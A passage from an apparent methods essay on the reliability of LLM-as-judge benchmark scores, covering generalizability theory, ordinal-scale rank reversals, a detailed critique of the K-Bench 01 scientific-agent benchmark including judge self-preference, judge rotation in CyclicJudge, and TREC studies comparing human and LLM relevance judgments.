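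With a pass mark of 65 percent, the better model would pass with its score of 0.66, although only 60 percent of its replies are supportive. This judge is too generous at that level, whereas the earlier one was too strict, and the scores alone don't show which kind of judge the group has. A model that never wrote a supportive reply would get a yes for 30 percent of its replies. A flawless model would get a yes for only 90 percent, so it would probably fail if the pass mark were 95 percent.

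The ranking can be wrong if the error rates differ between models. Suppose specificity falls to 0.5 for the weaker model only, perhaps because the judge mistakes warm phrasing for helpfulness in its replies. The weaker model now scores 0.70, ahead of the better model's 0.66, because the drop in specificity adds 10 points to its score and the real difference between the models was worth only 6. Fiedler found this kind of reversal between two real models on biology questions. Human labels can correct for such errors, but they have to cover each model separately if the error rates differ.

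### Reliability for ranks and for levels

So far the judge has been a single fixed instrument, but the group could have picked a different LLM or worded the rubric differently. Readers will want to know how much the scores would have changed. Generalizability theory estimates this. Lee Cronbach, who had co-written the 1955 paper on constructs, set it out in a 1972 book with three colleagues. The theory splits the variation in scores by source, and which sources count as error depends on how people want to use the scores.

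Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, works through an example in language testing. The 120 objects of measurement are short texts in which learners of English ask a professor for more time. Three LLM judges score each text from 0 to 5, under four wordings of the same rubric, with five runs of every combination. Kishore simulated all 7,200 scores from variances chosen in advance, so the numbers illustrate the method and are not findings about real judges. The analysis gave these estimates:

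| Source of variation | Variance | Error for ranking? | Error for levels? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts differ in quality | 1.089 | No, this is the signal | No, this is the signal |
| Wordings differ in severity | 0.053 | No | Yes |
| Judges differ in severity | 0.077 | No | Yes |
| A wording's severity depends on the judge | 0.009 | No | Yes |
| Wordings order the texts differently | 0.052 | Yes | Yes |
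| Judges order the texts differently | 0.154 | Yes | Yes |
| Combinations of judge and wording order the texts differently | 0.072 | Yes | Yes |
| Variation between runs, and whatever remains | 0.108 | Yes | Yes |

The sources that can reorder the texts make up the relative error variance. Write $o$ for the objects being scored, $w$ for wordings, $j$ for judges and $e$ for the remainder. With $n_w$ wordings, $n_j$ judges and $n_r$ runs, the relative error variance of an average score is

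$$\sigma^2_{\text{rel}} = \frac{\sigma^2_{ow}}{n_w} + \frac{\sigma^2_{oj}}{n_j} + \frac{\sigma^2_{owj}}{n_w n_j} + \frac{\sigma^2_{e}}{n_w n_j n_r}$$

The absolute error variance adds the differences in severity, which raise or lower every score together:

$$\sigma^2_{\text{abs}} = \sigma^2_{\text{rel}} + \frac{\sigma^2_{w}}{n_w} + \frac{\sigma^2_{j}}{n_j} + \frac{\sigma^2_{wj}}{n_w n_j}$$

Each kind of error has its own coefficient, which gives the signal as a share of signal plus error:

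$$E\rho^2 = \frac{\sigma^2_o}{\sigma^2_o + \sigma^2_{\text{rel}}}, \qquad \Phi = \frac{\sigma^2_o}{\sigma^2_o + \sigma^2_{\text{abs}}}$$

The generalizability coefficient, $E\rho^2$, suits rankings, and the dependability coefficient, $\Phi$, suits cut scores. *A Multi-Faceted Approach to Scrutinizing the Reliability of a Measure* (Talbot, 2017) makes the same division in Glaser's terms, with norm-referenced decisions depending on relative error and criterion-referenced decisions on absolute error. $\Phi$ cannot exceed $E\rho^2$, because absolute error includes all of the relative error.

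For one judge, one wording and one run, the relative error is 0.386 and the absolute error 0.525, so $E\rho^2$ is 0.74 and $\Phi$ is 0.67. Averaging over four wordings and three judges raises them to 0.93 and 0.90. Running one judge five times under one wording raises $E\rho^2$ only to 0.78, whereas using two judges and two wordings raises it to 0.88 with four runs in total. For single combinations of judge and wording, agreement between repeated runs had a median Krippendorff's alpha of 0.93, so checking only that agreement would have given a far too optimistic picture of reliability.

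The research group can't reuse these figures, because it wants to rank models and Kishore ranks responses. In the group's analysis, the models would be the objects of measurement, and the 200 messages would be another source of variation, alongside judges and wordings. Some messages suit some models better than others, which counts as error in a ranking. Six models are also very few for estimating how much models vary. And because the group has used only one judge and one wording, it can't yet estimate how much the scores would change with another judge or wording.

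Both coefficients also depend on the panel. If the objects in the simulation were half as spread out in quality and the errors stayed the same, the signal variance would fall to a quarter, and the coefficients would drop from 0.93 and 0.90 to about 0.77 and 0.70. A panel of six similar models can therefore produce low coefficients even with a decent judge. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) demonstrates this with KR-20, a related coefficient that measures how consistently the items of a checklist rank responses. In simulations with a fixed judge error rate of 4.72 percent, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending only on how much the responses varied.

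Zhu also warns against reading $\Phi$ as the probability that a pass or fail verdict is correct. A version of $\Phi$ for specific pass marks was between 0.54 and 0.68 even though every verdict was correct.

Real judges may differ from the simulated ones. Song, Lee and Jiao (2025), in *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory*, had two human raters and seven LLMs score 120 texts by 30 learners of Chinese. The LLMs differed less in severity than the two people did, but they disagreed more about which learners wrote better. With two raters and two tasks of each type, $E\rho^2$ was 0.71 for the LLMs and 0.81 for the people. The sample is small and the LLMs, which included GPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are old. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that rankings are safe because judges differ mainly in severity.

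Neither coefficient measures how well the judges agree with people. If all three judges were two marks too generous, $\Phi$ would stay the same, because it counts only the differences among them. A bias that the judges share can raise both coefficients. Kishore built such a bias into the simulation by making the judges, but not the human raters, reward length. The coefficients counted the resulting variance as signal, and only a separate comparison with human scores revealed the bias. In a ranking of models, a shared preference for long replies is a $d_i$ that every judge agrees on.

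### When averages change the order

The score model assumes that the judge's marks are evenly spaced. Uneven spacing can reverse a ranking of averages even if the judge favours no model, as in the earlier example of a 9 that counts as a 10. A case on a five-point scale shows exactly when this can happen.

Suppose model X receives ratings of 1, 5 and 5, and model Y receives 3, 3 and 4. X has the higher mean, 3.67 to 3.33. If we keep the order of the ratings but count a 3 as 4 and a 4 as 4.5, Y's mean rises to 4.17 and X's stays at 3.67. This relabelling assumes that the step from 2 to 3 is the important one, which is reasonable if a 3 means "acceptable" and a 2 means "hurtful". A smaller change, numbering the five ratings 1, 2.2, 3.4, 4.3 and 5, also puts Y ahead.

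To see when this can happen, write the mean as a sum over steps. If the ratings carry the values $v_1 < v_2 < \dots < v_K$, and $R_k$ is the share of a model's ratings at level $k$ or above, then

$$\text{mean} = v_1 + \sum_{k=2}^{K} (v_k - v_{k-1})\,R_k$$

The difference between two models' means is therefore the sum of the differences in $R_k$, weighted by the sizes of the steps. Relabelling can change the weights but can't make them negative.

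| Ratings at or above | Model X (1, 5, 5) | Model Y (3, 3, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 100% |
| 3 | 67% | 100% |
| 4 | 67% | 33% |
| 5 | 67% | 0% |

Y is ahead in the first two rows and X in the last two, so the choice of step sizes determines which model has the higher mean. If one model had been at least level in every row and ahead in at least one, no relabelling could have reversed the order. Statisticians call this condition first-order stochastic dominance. Without it, a single row in the other model's favour can reverse the order if that step is large enough. The group can check any pair in its panel by computing, for each mark from 2 to 10, the share of each model's replies that reached it. A's lead of 2.5 marks over F may well pass this check, but a lead of 0.2 or 0.3 could easily fail it.

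When dominance fails, the reason can be informative. *Meaningful Comparisons With Ordinal-Scale Items* (Schnuerch, Haaf and colleagues, 2022) uses an invented survey in which 40 percent of Marines and 5 percent of college students say that they are never sad, while 30 percent of the Marines and 20 percent of the students say that they always are. The students have the higher average, but calling them "sadder" would hide the most interesting difference, which is that the Marines give both extreme answers more often. Similarly, model X is excellent two times out of three and terrible otherwise, while Y is consistently mediocre. For people in distress, X's terrible replies may matter more than its average.

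The economists Bond and Lang brought this problem to wide attention in *The sad truth about happiness scales* (2019). They looked at nine prominent areas of happiness research and found that plausible changes to the scale reversed the standard results. Their argument goes beyond relabelling the answers, because they treat each answer as covering a range of happiness. In an example from their 2016 draft, 28 percent of group B are "very happy" and 19 percent "not too happy", against 20 percent each in group A, so B dominates on the reported answers. But if happiness follows a bell curve in each group, the answers imply that B's happiness is more spread out, so the unhappiest people in B are worse off than the unhappiest in A. Stretching the bottom of the scale far enough would then put A ahead. On this view, dominance in an LLM judge's marks makes a ranking safe only if replies with the same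 mark are about equally good, or if differences among them don't favour one model.

Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, tested how often such reversals are realistic. They reproduced 73 economics papers on wellbeing, with more than 28,000 estimates. About 60 percent of the results could change sign if any order-preserving relabelling was allowed, but only about 25 percent could under relabellings they considered plausible. Precise estimates were much harder to reverse. In their experiments, survey respondents used scales almost linearly. They also consider the spread within categories a minor issue, because whole-number and continuous answers about life satisfaction led to nearly identical results. These findings are reassuring about clear differences between groups of people, but the 25 percent figure doesn't apply to benchmarks, because an LLM judge may space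 its marks differently from a person describing their own life.

The group could avoid the problem by ranking on medians, as *Robust Ranking of Happiness Outcomes* (2019) proposes for happiness surveys, because relabelling can't change the order of the medians. But X's median of 5 doesn't reflect the terrible reply, and with whole-number marks several of the six models might share a median of 8.

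*Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* prefers a many-facet Rasch model, which estimates the size of the steps from the data. In this model, the log-odds of a reply receiving mark $k$ instead of $k-1$ are

$$\log\frac{P(k)}{P(k-1)} = \theta - \delta - \alpha - \tau_k$$

where $\theta$ is the tested model's quality, $\delta$ the difficulty of the message, $\alpha$ the judge's severity and $\tau_k$ the height of the step to mark $k$. This takes care of unequal steps and of judges who differ in severity. It has no term for a judge that favours a particular model, so differential bias would still distort the estimates of $\theta$. And adding the same number to every $\theta$ and every $\alpha$ leaves all the probabilities unchanged, which means that the scale has no fixed zero and a pass mark on it would still have to come from people.

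## A worked case: the K-Bench 01 scientific-agent benchmark

Brueckner, Patel and colleagues (2026) faced the same choice as the invented research group with K-Bench 01, a real benchmark, because they had scores from LLM judges but none from people. *K-Bench* tested nine models as scientific agents. An agent is a model that works through a task with tools, such as web search and a command line, and can leave files for the user.

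All four authors work for K-Dense, which sells a scientific-agent platform called K-Dense Web, and the test requests came from that platform's users. K-Dense built none of the nine models, so it has no obvious stake in which one ranks first. But its product adds tools and instructions to models like these, so it benefits if they look good overall. The paper discloses this and asks readers to weigh the results accordingly.

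### 178 requests and no human scores

K-Bench 01 drew 200 user sessions at random from about 18,000 and kept the 178 that ran under all nine models, because some models refuse some requests. Each task is the user's first message, verbatim, plus any attached files. A scientist might attach three papers and ask whether an effect replicates. These requests have no reference answer, so the scores depend entirely on the judges.

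Each of the nine models attempted each task once, with the same tools, for a total of 1,602 runs. Three LLM judges then scored every run: GPT-5.6 Sol from OpenAI, Grok 4.5 from xAI and Qwen 3.8 Max from Alibaba. The first two were also among the models being tested. K-Bench 01 removed model names from everything the judges saw, though a model's writing style may still identify it. The judges could also open the files that a run had produced, and opened four on average. This is a strength of the design, because a judge that reads only the final answer can't check whether a promised spreadsheet exists.

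Under the rubric, judges give whole-number scores from 0 to 10 on eight dimensions, such as scientific accuracy and communication, and an overall score that is not their average. An 8 means "a domain scientist would accept the work with minor edits". Judges are also told that scores must discriminate and that they shouldn't cluster their marks at 6 and 7.

No scientist scored any of the runs or did any of the tasks for comparison. The definition of an 8 therefore comes only from the judges' instructions, and nobody has checked whether scientists would accept the work that received that score.

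### Agreement on order

These are the average overall scores from each judge:

| Model | GPT-5.6 Sol as judge | Grok 4.5 as judge | Qwen 3.8 Max as judge | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.90 | 8.01 | 8.20 | 8.04 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 6.40 | 8.15 | 8.29 | 7.61 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 7.17 | 7.49 | 7.71 | 7.46 |
| Kimi K3 | 6.15 | 7.54 | 7.81 | 7.17 |
| Grok 4.5 | 6.15 | 7.26 | 7.46 | 6.96 |
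| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 4.80 | 6.13 | 6.59 | 5.84 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 3.76 | 4.54 | 4.52 | 4.27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.61 | 4.02 | 3.94 | 3.86 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 2.42 | 3.00 | 2.93 | 2.78 |
| Average | 5.37 | 6.24 | 6.38 | 6.00 |

The authors summarise the agreement on order with Kendall's W, a statistic that runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means that all the judges produced the same ranking. To compute it, add up the ranks that each model received. If the judges agree, the totals spread out, because one model collects all the first places and another all the last places. If they contradict one another, the totals bunch together. W is the spread of the totals divided by the largest spread possible. Legendre (2005), in *Species Associations*, an article that uses W to find mite species that share habitats, gives the formula. With $p$ judges, $n$ models and a rank total $R_i$ for model $i$, and leaving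 out a small correction for ties, it is

$$S = \sum_{i=1}^{n}(R_i - \bar{R})^2, \qquad W = \frac{12\,S}{p^2(n^3-n)}$$

In K-Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol ranks first once and second twice, for a total of 5. Claude Opus 5 ranks first twice and third once, also for a total of 5. The other totals, going down the table, are 10, 10.5, 14.5, 18, 21, 24 and 27 (the half points come from a tie between Kimi K3 and Grok 4.5). The average total is 15, so $S$ is 515.5. The largest possible value is 540, which gives W = 0.955. Three judges who ranked at random would average about 0.33, so these judges agree far more than chance would predict.

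A W of 0.955 is also easier to reach than it seems, because the models differ so much. Their pooled averages run from 2.78 to 8.04, and some of the weak models failed in ways any judge would notice. Nemotron 3 Ultra stopped before finishing in 64.6 percent of its runs and Muse Spark 1.2 in 52.8 percent, and unfinished runs averaged 2.18 across the benchmark. W recomputed from the table is 0.73 for the top five models alone and 0.56 for the top four. Someone choosing an agent for a laboratory is probably choosing among those four, and 0.955 greatly overstates how well the judges agree on them.

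Brueckner and colleagues also overstate what W covers when they write that it shows the judges ranked 1,602 runs in nearly the same order. They computed W from nine averages per judge. For individual runs, the average rank correlation between two judges was 0.83, which is still high but leaves much more room for disagreement about any one run.

The nine models make 36 pairs. All three judges agree on the order of 32 of them, and one more is the tie. In the other three, GPT-5.6 Sol disagrees with both other judges, each time ranking an OpenAI model above a competitor's: itself above Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Luna above Claude Opus 5, and GPT-5.6 Luna above Kimi K3.

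### Disagreement on level

W uses only ranks, so it would still be 0.955 if Qwen 3.8 Max had scored every model two points lower. AgreeStat's *Measures of Association and Concordance*, a handbook chapter on agreement between raters, warns that ratings can change noticeably without affecting rank-based measures.

K-Bench's judges score at different levels. GPT-5.6 Sol's average is about a point lower than those of the other two. Grok 4.5 and Qwen 3.8 Max each score two models above 8, the threshold for "acceptable" work, while GPT-5.6 Sol scores none above it, including itself. The pooled average puts one model above the threshold, at 8.04. Its 95 percent interval, from 7.80 to 8.23, reflects only the choice of tasks, and a different judge could move the score well outside it. The number of models whose average work is "acceptable" could therefore be zero, one or two, depending on whether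 one judge's scores or the pooled average is used.

The gap is even wider on a yes-or-no rubric question about whether the user would be satisfied without any follow-up. GPT-5.6 Sol answered yes for 22.2 percent of runs and Qwen 3.8 Max for 48.9 percent.

GPT-5.6 Sol scores every model lower than the other judges do, but the difference ranges from 0.21 points for itself to 1.82 for Claude Opus 5. If it were only a stricter judge, the difference would be similar for every model. Some variation is unavoidable because a model near zero has few points to lose, but GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 are both near the top of the scale, so this can't explain the gap between them. In the terms of the score model, GPT-5.6 Sol differs from the other judges in differential bias as well as severity.

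### Who is first

Brueckner and colleagues measured how far each contestant judge favours itself. They took the gap between the score a judge gives itself and the average score it gives the other models, and subtracted the same gap as the other judges see it. Suppose a judge gives itself an average of $A$ and the other models an average of $B$, while the other judges give it $A'$ and those same models $B'$. Its self-preference is then

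$$SP = (A - B) - (A' - B')$$ Severity cancels within each bracket. The model's real lead over the others cancels between the brackets, as long as the judges stretch the scale by about the same amount.

GPT-5.6 Sol gave itself 7.90 and the other models 5.06 on average, a gap of 2.84. The other two judges gave it 8.10 and the rest 6.09, a gap of 2.01. Its self-preference is the difference between the two gaps, 0.83 points. The same calculation for Grok 4.5 gives 0.11.

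GPT-5.6 Sol is also the only judge that ranks itself first, and its pooled lead over Claude Opus 5 is 0.42. The K-Bench 01 paper notes that the self-preference, 0.83, is about twice the lead. But the pooled score averages three judges, so that bias adds only about 0.28. The rest of the lead comes from the same judge's score of 6.40 for Claude Opus 5, which the other two gave 8.15 and 8.29. Without GPT-5.6 Sol's scores, Claude Opus 5 would lead by about 0.12.

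The paper is still right to call the top of the table unresolved. Claude Opus 5's lead of 0.12 is small. The choice of tasks alone makes each model's pooled average uncertain by about 0.2 in either direction, and each model had only one attempt per task. GPT-5.6 Sol may also have noticed real faults in Claude Opus 5's work that the other judges missed, and only people who know the science could determine whether it did.

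Adding more tasks wouldn't resolve it either. K-Bench 01 sampled its tasks in two batches, of 93 and 85, and the pooled order of all nine models was the same in both. The order didn't change with the tasks because the same three judges, with whatever biases they have, scored both batches.

GPT-5.6 Luna's place is just as doubtful. GPT-5.6 Sol, a judge from the same model family, ranks it second, while the other judges rank it fourth. Brueckner and colleagues can't tell whether Sol recognises the family style or assesses quality differently, and they call Luna's pooled rank the least trustworthy number in the study.

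### Are the tasks "not solved"?

The paper's abstract handles the choice between ranking and threshold well. It says that the order of the systems is reproducible, that the absolute level of the scores is a property of the instrument, and that first place is unsettled. Few benchmark papers publish this much evidence against their own headline numbers.

But the same abstract reports that 47.6 percent of all scores fall below 8, the score the paper elsewhere calls "the acceptable line". A section headed "The tasks are not solved" reports that 12.4 percent of the tasks were not solved by any model, meaning that no model satisfied a majority of the judges. Supporting these absolute claims requires the human data that K-Bench lacks.

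K-Bench 01 could be defended as only describing scores under its rubric. The 47.6 percent of judgments below 8 is accurate in that sense, but it also depends on which models were tested. The share was 38.8 percent for Qwen 3.8 Max and 61.1 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and the paper's figures for each model imply that it would have been about 24 percent if the benchmark had covered only the top five models. The 47.6 percent also doesn't measure how much work was unacceptable, because it pools the overall scores with the eight dimensions. An 8 for tool use means competent work "with minor waste", which doesn't tell a scientist whether to accept the result. On the overall score alone, about 57 percent of judgments fell below 8.

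So the figure is valid as a description of three judges, nine models and one set of instructions. But once K-Bench 01 calls 8 the acceptable line, most readers will take the figure as a statement about scientists.

A better defence is that even the most lenient judge marked 51 percent of runs as less than fully successful. *Introducing K-Bench 01*, K-Dense's launch post, calls this a conservative floor on how much is unsolved, but the range of three LLM judges' scores doesn't limit how lenient or strict scientists could be. Scientists could be more lenient than all three, just as Lyu and Thompson's workers were more lenient than most LLM judges. They could also be stricter, since they would catch errors that the judges missed.

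Some evidence about absolute performance doesn't depend on the judges. A program can count the runs that broke off before finishing, which were 258 of the 1,602. This supports a claim that Nemotron 3 Ultra often fails to complete such tasks, but not that GPT-5.6 Sol does, since none of its runs broke off. Almost half of all runs left no output file, but that is harder to interpret because a written answer is enough for some requests.

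The claim that every model "presents its work better than it does the work" compares scores on two different scales. Communication averages 7.33 and scientific accuracy 6.22, with communication ahead for all nine models. But the judges may mark accuracy more strictly, which may also explain the "blind spot" that Huang and colleagues found in advice restraint. Accuracy is the dimension on which K-Bench's judges differ most in how high they score, by 1.47 points on average.

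### How the claims changed outside the paper

K-Dense qualified the results less when it promoted them. The launch post says that "only one clears the acceptability bar". K-Dense's *Publications*, a page that lists the company's papers, says in its short summary of the paper that no model clears the bar. The qualification "under all three judges" appears only in the abstract below, and it matters because two of the judges put two models above 8. K-Dense's *Benchmarks* is more careful, saying that no model "clearly" clears the bar. In a newsletter, K-Dense (2026) asked which model performs best on scientific applications and told readers that the paper had answers, although the paper leaves that question open.

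The launch post includes most of the caveats, among them the self-preference and the missing human baseline. It then presents the low scores as the gap that K-Dense's own platform exists to close. The absolute claim, which has the weakest support, is the one that helps sell the platform. K-Bench didn't test the platform, so it provides no evidence that the platform closes any gap.

K-Dense's post tells readers who doubt the pooled ranking to trust the neutral judge or the unanimous success rates, "which no single judge can move". The advice about unanimous rates is wrong, because any single judge can lower them by voting no. A majority of judges called 75 percent of Claude Opus 5's runs fully successful, against 71 percent of GPT-5.6 Sol's. Requiring unanimity reversed the order, with 23 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 56 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also gives GPT-5.6 Sol's severity toward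 Claude Opus 5 more influence than the pooled average does, and the paper warns against reading the gap as a property of the models.

Outsiders can't supply the missing human scores because K-Dense doesn't plan to release the requests or the models' outputs, which contain users' material. It does plan to release the score tables, which will let others check the arithmetic. Unless K-Dense asks scientists to score some of the work, no one will have tested what a score of 8 means.

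### A headline that fits the design

The existing data would support a summary like this in place of "only one clears the acceptability bar":

On 178 requests from K-Dense Web users, all three LLM judges scored GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Luna, Kimi K3 and Grok 4.5 above the other four models tested. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the judges, ranked itself first, while the other two judges ranked Claude Opus 5 first. No scientist scored the work, so these results do not show how much of it a scientist would accept.

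## Checking whether the ranking can be trusted

K-Bench's three judges agreed on which five models were best, but not on which of them came first. Any group with several LLM judges can check which parts of its ranking depend on the judge. It is harder to find out whether an order that all the judges agree on is correct. For the supportive-conversation benchmark, the cheapest first step is to have other LLMs score the same replies.

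### Change the judge

In *CyclicJudge*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026) had five models take two benchmarks and then score their own and one another's work. The models were Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 3.3 70B and the much smaller Qwen 2.5 7B. MT-Bench has 80 two-part questions on general subjects, and judges score the answers from 1 to 10. MindEval has 50 scenarios. In each one, the model holds a ten-turn therapy session with a simulated patient, and judges score qualities such as empathy and safety from 1 to 5. The researchers collected ten answers to every MT-Bench question and five sessions for every MindEval scenario, so chance has little effect on the full results.

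The usual statistic for comparing two rankings is Kendall's τ (tau). Take every possible pair of models, and count the pairs that both rankings put in the same order, $C$, and the pairs that they put in opposite orders, $D$. With $n$ models and no ties,

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Identical rankings give 1 and exactly reversed ones give −1. Five models form ten pairs, so a single reversed pair gives 0.8. The share of reversed pairs is always $(1-\tau)/2$, which is often easier to interpret than τ. (Kendall's W, which K-Bench used, summarises any number of rankings at once, whereas τ compares two.)

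The table shows which model each judge put first, and how closely the judge's ranking matched the average of all five judges.

| Judge | First on MT-Bench | τ | First on MindEval | τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemini 3 Flash | 0.2 | GPT-5.2 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 0.8 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3 Flash | 1.0 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.0 |
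| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3 Flash | 0.8 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.0 |

On MT-Bench, three different models come first, depending on the judge. Qwen is a poor judge there. When each model gave one answer per question, Qwen's average marks for all five models lay between 7.87 and 8.02, and it put itself in a tie for first place, although the judges as a whole ranked it last. The other four judges all put Llama fourth and Qwen fifth. They disagreed only about the top three, which averaged 8.75, 8.72 and 8.61 across all the judges. An accurate summary of MT-Bench would therefore give Gemini, GPT-5.2 and Claude a shared first place.

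To find out where the instability comes from, Zhu and colleagues split the uncertainty in a model's average score into parts. Suppose a model gives $m$ answers to each of $n$ questions, and $K$ judges, drawn at random from a set of $K_{\text{tot}}$, score every answer. The variance of the average is then

$$\text{Var}(\bar{X}) = \frac{\sigma^2_\alpha}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2_\beta}{nm} + \frac{\sigma^2_\varepsilon}{nmK} + \frac{\sigma^2_\gamma}{K}\cdot\frac{K_{\text{tot}}-K}{K_{\text{tot}}-1}$$

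Here $\sigma^2_\alpha$ measures how much the model's scores differ between questions, $\sigma^2_\beta$ how much they differ between answers to the same question, and $\sigma^2_\gamma$ how much the judges' average scores for the model differ. The remaining variance is $\sigma^2_\varepsilon$. Adding questions shrinks the first three terms but not the last, the $\sigma^2_\gamma$ term, which only more judges can reduce. For GPT-5.2 on MT-Bench, with one answer per question and one judge, the first three terms add up to about 0.016 and the last is 0.339.

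The judge term makes up more than 94 percent of the variance for every model on MT-Bench, but much of it doesn't affect the ranking. Zhu and colleagues estimate the term for one model at a time, so it includes each judge's overall severity, which cancels when models are compared. For example, the judges' average scores have a variance of 0.43 for Gemini and 0.34 for GPT-5.2, but the gap between the two models has a variance of only 0.06. That is still a standard deviation of 0.25 marks, much larger than Gemini's average lead of 0.03. Almost all of the disagreement comes from GPT-5.2, which scores itself 0.47 above Gemini, while the other four judges score Gemini higher by 0.11 to 0.19. The top place on K-Bench similarly depended on a self-preferring judge.

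MindEval's ranking is much steadier. Four of its five judges produce the same order, and Zhu and colleagues suggest two reasons. A rubric written for therapy may leave less room for judges' bias toward particular styles. MindEval's scores also vary less across scenarios and sessions, because every scenario uses the same rubric and each session averages over ten turns.

Wider gaps between the models partly explain why the judges agree more on the ranking on MindEval than on MT-Bench. Claude leads MindEval by half a mark on a scale only four marks wide, and a lead that large can survive a good deal of bias. Wide gaps don't explain everything, because all five judges also put GPT-5.2 ahead of Gemini, where the gap is only 0.08. Closer agreement on the level of the scores can't be the reason, since the judges' averages for every model are more spread out on MindEval than on MT-Bench, relative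 to the width of the scale.

Zhu and colleagues propose a remedy called CyclicJudge, which rotates the judges. The first judge scores the first answer, the second judge the second answer, and so on, so that every judge scores an equal share of each model's work and the total number of judge calls is the same as with a single judge. They tested this on MT-Bench with five judge calls per question and 5,000 random trials. Rotation produced a different winner from the full set of judges in 20 percent of trials, compared with 27 percent when all five judges scored one answer and 51 percent when one randomly chosen judge scored everything. With ten times as many calls, the rate fell to 0.2 percent for rotation but stayed at about 50 percent for the single judge.

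That is a useful result for anyone on a budget, but the trials compare rotation with the average of the same five judges. If all five favor long answers, rotation will reproduce that preference. The trials also give a method credit for recovering a winner that leads by 0.03 marks, a difference that shouldn't matter much to readers.

A judge's severity also varies between benchmarks. Gemini was the most lenient judge on MT-Bench and one of the harshest on MindEval. So the research group can't look up a correction for its judge and has to rerun the 200 messages with other judges. The six models form 15 pairs to examine, and the group should report any pair whose order changes between judges as unresolved.

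### People who disagree can still produce the same order

Researchers who build search engines have worked on this problem for decades. They compare systems on test collections, which consist of documents, search requests and people's judgments of which documents are relevant to each request. Many of these collections come from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), which the US standards institute NIST runs.

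Relevance is a matter of opinion, so a different assessor might have put a different system first. *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness* (Voorhees, 2000) tested this by scoring the same systems with different people's judgments. The overlap between assessors' judgments was only around 0.4, where 1 would be full agreement, but the order of the systems hardly changed. A slide in NIST's *Stability of Laboratory Tests* gives a mean τ of 0.938 between rankings from different sets of judgments, so about 3 percent of pairs of systems changed places.

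This is the best precedent for publishing a ranking when people disagree about individual replies. It works because an assessor who is strict about one request is strict with every system, and other quirks mostly average out over many requests. But the errors must be unrelated to the systems. *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* (Soboroff, 2024) describes a 2001 experiment in which they weren't. Soboroff and two colleagues ignored the assessors' judgments and treated documents picked at random from those the competing systems had found as the relevant ones, which made the best systems look like the worst.

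A later analysis explained why. Relevant documents tend to turn up in many systems' results, so picking at random from the documents that systems found in effect favored popular ones. The best and worst systems both lost points for returning unusual documents, even though the best systems' were good ones that the others had missed. An LLM judge that prefers typical replies could make the same mistake, and would make it consistently.

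Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2025), in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections*, repeated Voorhees's experiment on a 2019 collection with 43 short search queries. Eight researchers in the field graded documents again on a four-point scale, with two researchers for each query. They had little context; one query, "dog day afternoon meaning", could refer to a phrase or a film. The overlap with the original judgments fell to 0.15, yet τ between the rankings was still about 0.90.

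Some systems moved much more than that average suggests, especially those that used large language models or had learned from them. Parry and colleagues also turned the new assessors' combined grades into a ranking of documents and scored it as they would a system's. Under the original judgments, this ranking scored 0.81 on nDCG, a measure from 0 to 1 that rewards putting the most relevant documents near the top. The leading systems scored between 0.78 and 0.80. Any system that scores above 0.81 on this collection may just be matching the preferences of the people who made the original judgments in 2019.

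### Weak entrants make a judge look better

The next step was to replace the assessors with an LLM. Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues (2024) tried this in *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models*, using 77 runs submitted by 19 teams to TREC 2024. (A run is one system's complete set of results.) NIST's assessors judged 27 queries in the traditional way. For the same queries, a tool called UMBRELA used GPT-4o to grade each passage from 0 to 3. The human and LLM rankings of the runs by nDCG agreed with τ = 0.89, so roughly one pair of runs in eighteen was reversed.

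UMBRELA graded more generously than the human assessors. It gave the top grade to 384 passages that the assessors had put one grade lower, compared with 263 that both gave the top grade. This leniency did little damage to the ranking, as the score model predicts for errors of severity. Averaging over queries mattered a great deal, however, since the mean τ was only 0.55 for a single query and 0.77 with nine queries instead of 27. Upadhyay and colleagues concluded that LLM judgments can replace human ones for comparing whole runs in evaluations like TREC.

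Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, reanalysed the same data, in which they count 75 systems. They suspected that some very weak systems were making agreement look easy, and recalculated τ without them:

| Systems compared | τ between human and LLM rankings | Pairs in opposite order |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.89 | about 5–6% |
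| Best 60 | 0.84 | 8% |
| Best 20 | 0.51 | 24% |
| Best 15 | 0.56 | 21% |

The human assessors ranked the LLM's top system fifth, and the LLM ranked the assessors' top system sixth. Someone who has built a new search system wants to know whether it beats the best existing ones. If the human ranking is right, the LLM's ranking is wrong about a quarter of the time for that comparison.

The drop is partly because correlation falls for any imperfect judge, including a second person, when only similar systems remain. K-Bench's agreement also fell sharply once the weak models were removed. Upadhyay and colleagues had no second human assessment of the same queries, so nobody knows what τ two people would have reached on the best 20 systems. Clarke and Dietz accept that chance may explain some of the discrepancies, since there were only 27 queries. The figure of 0.51 is good evidence that the top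 of this ranking was uncertain, but it doesn't show that the LLM was much worse than another person would have been.

*Limitations of Automatic Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (Otero, Parapar and Barreiro, 2025) found a similar pattern in five earlier years of TREC data. With nDCG, τ ranged from 0.80 to 0.90. A version of τ that penalises mistakes near the top more heavily was lower in every year, between 0.77 and 0.85. Some runs moved by more than 40 places on at least one measure.

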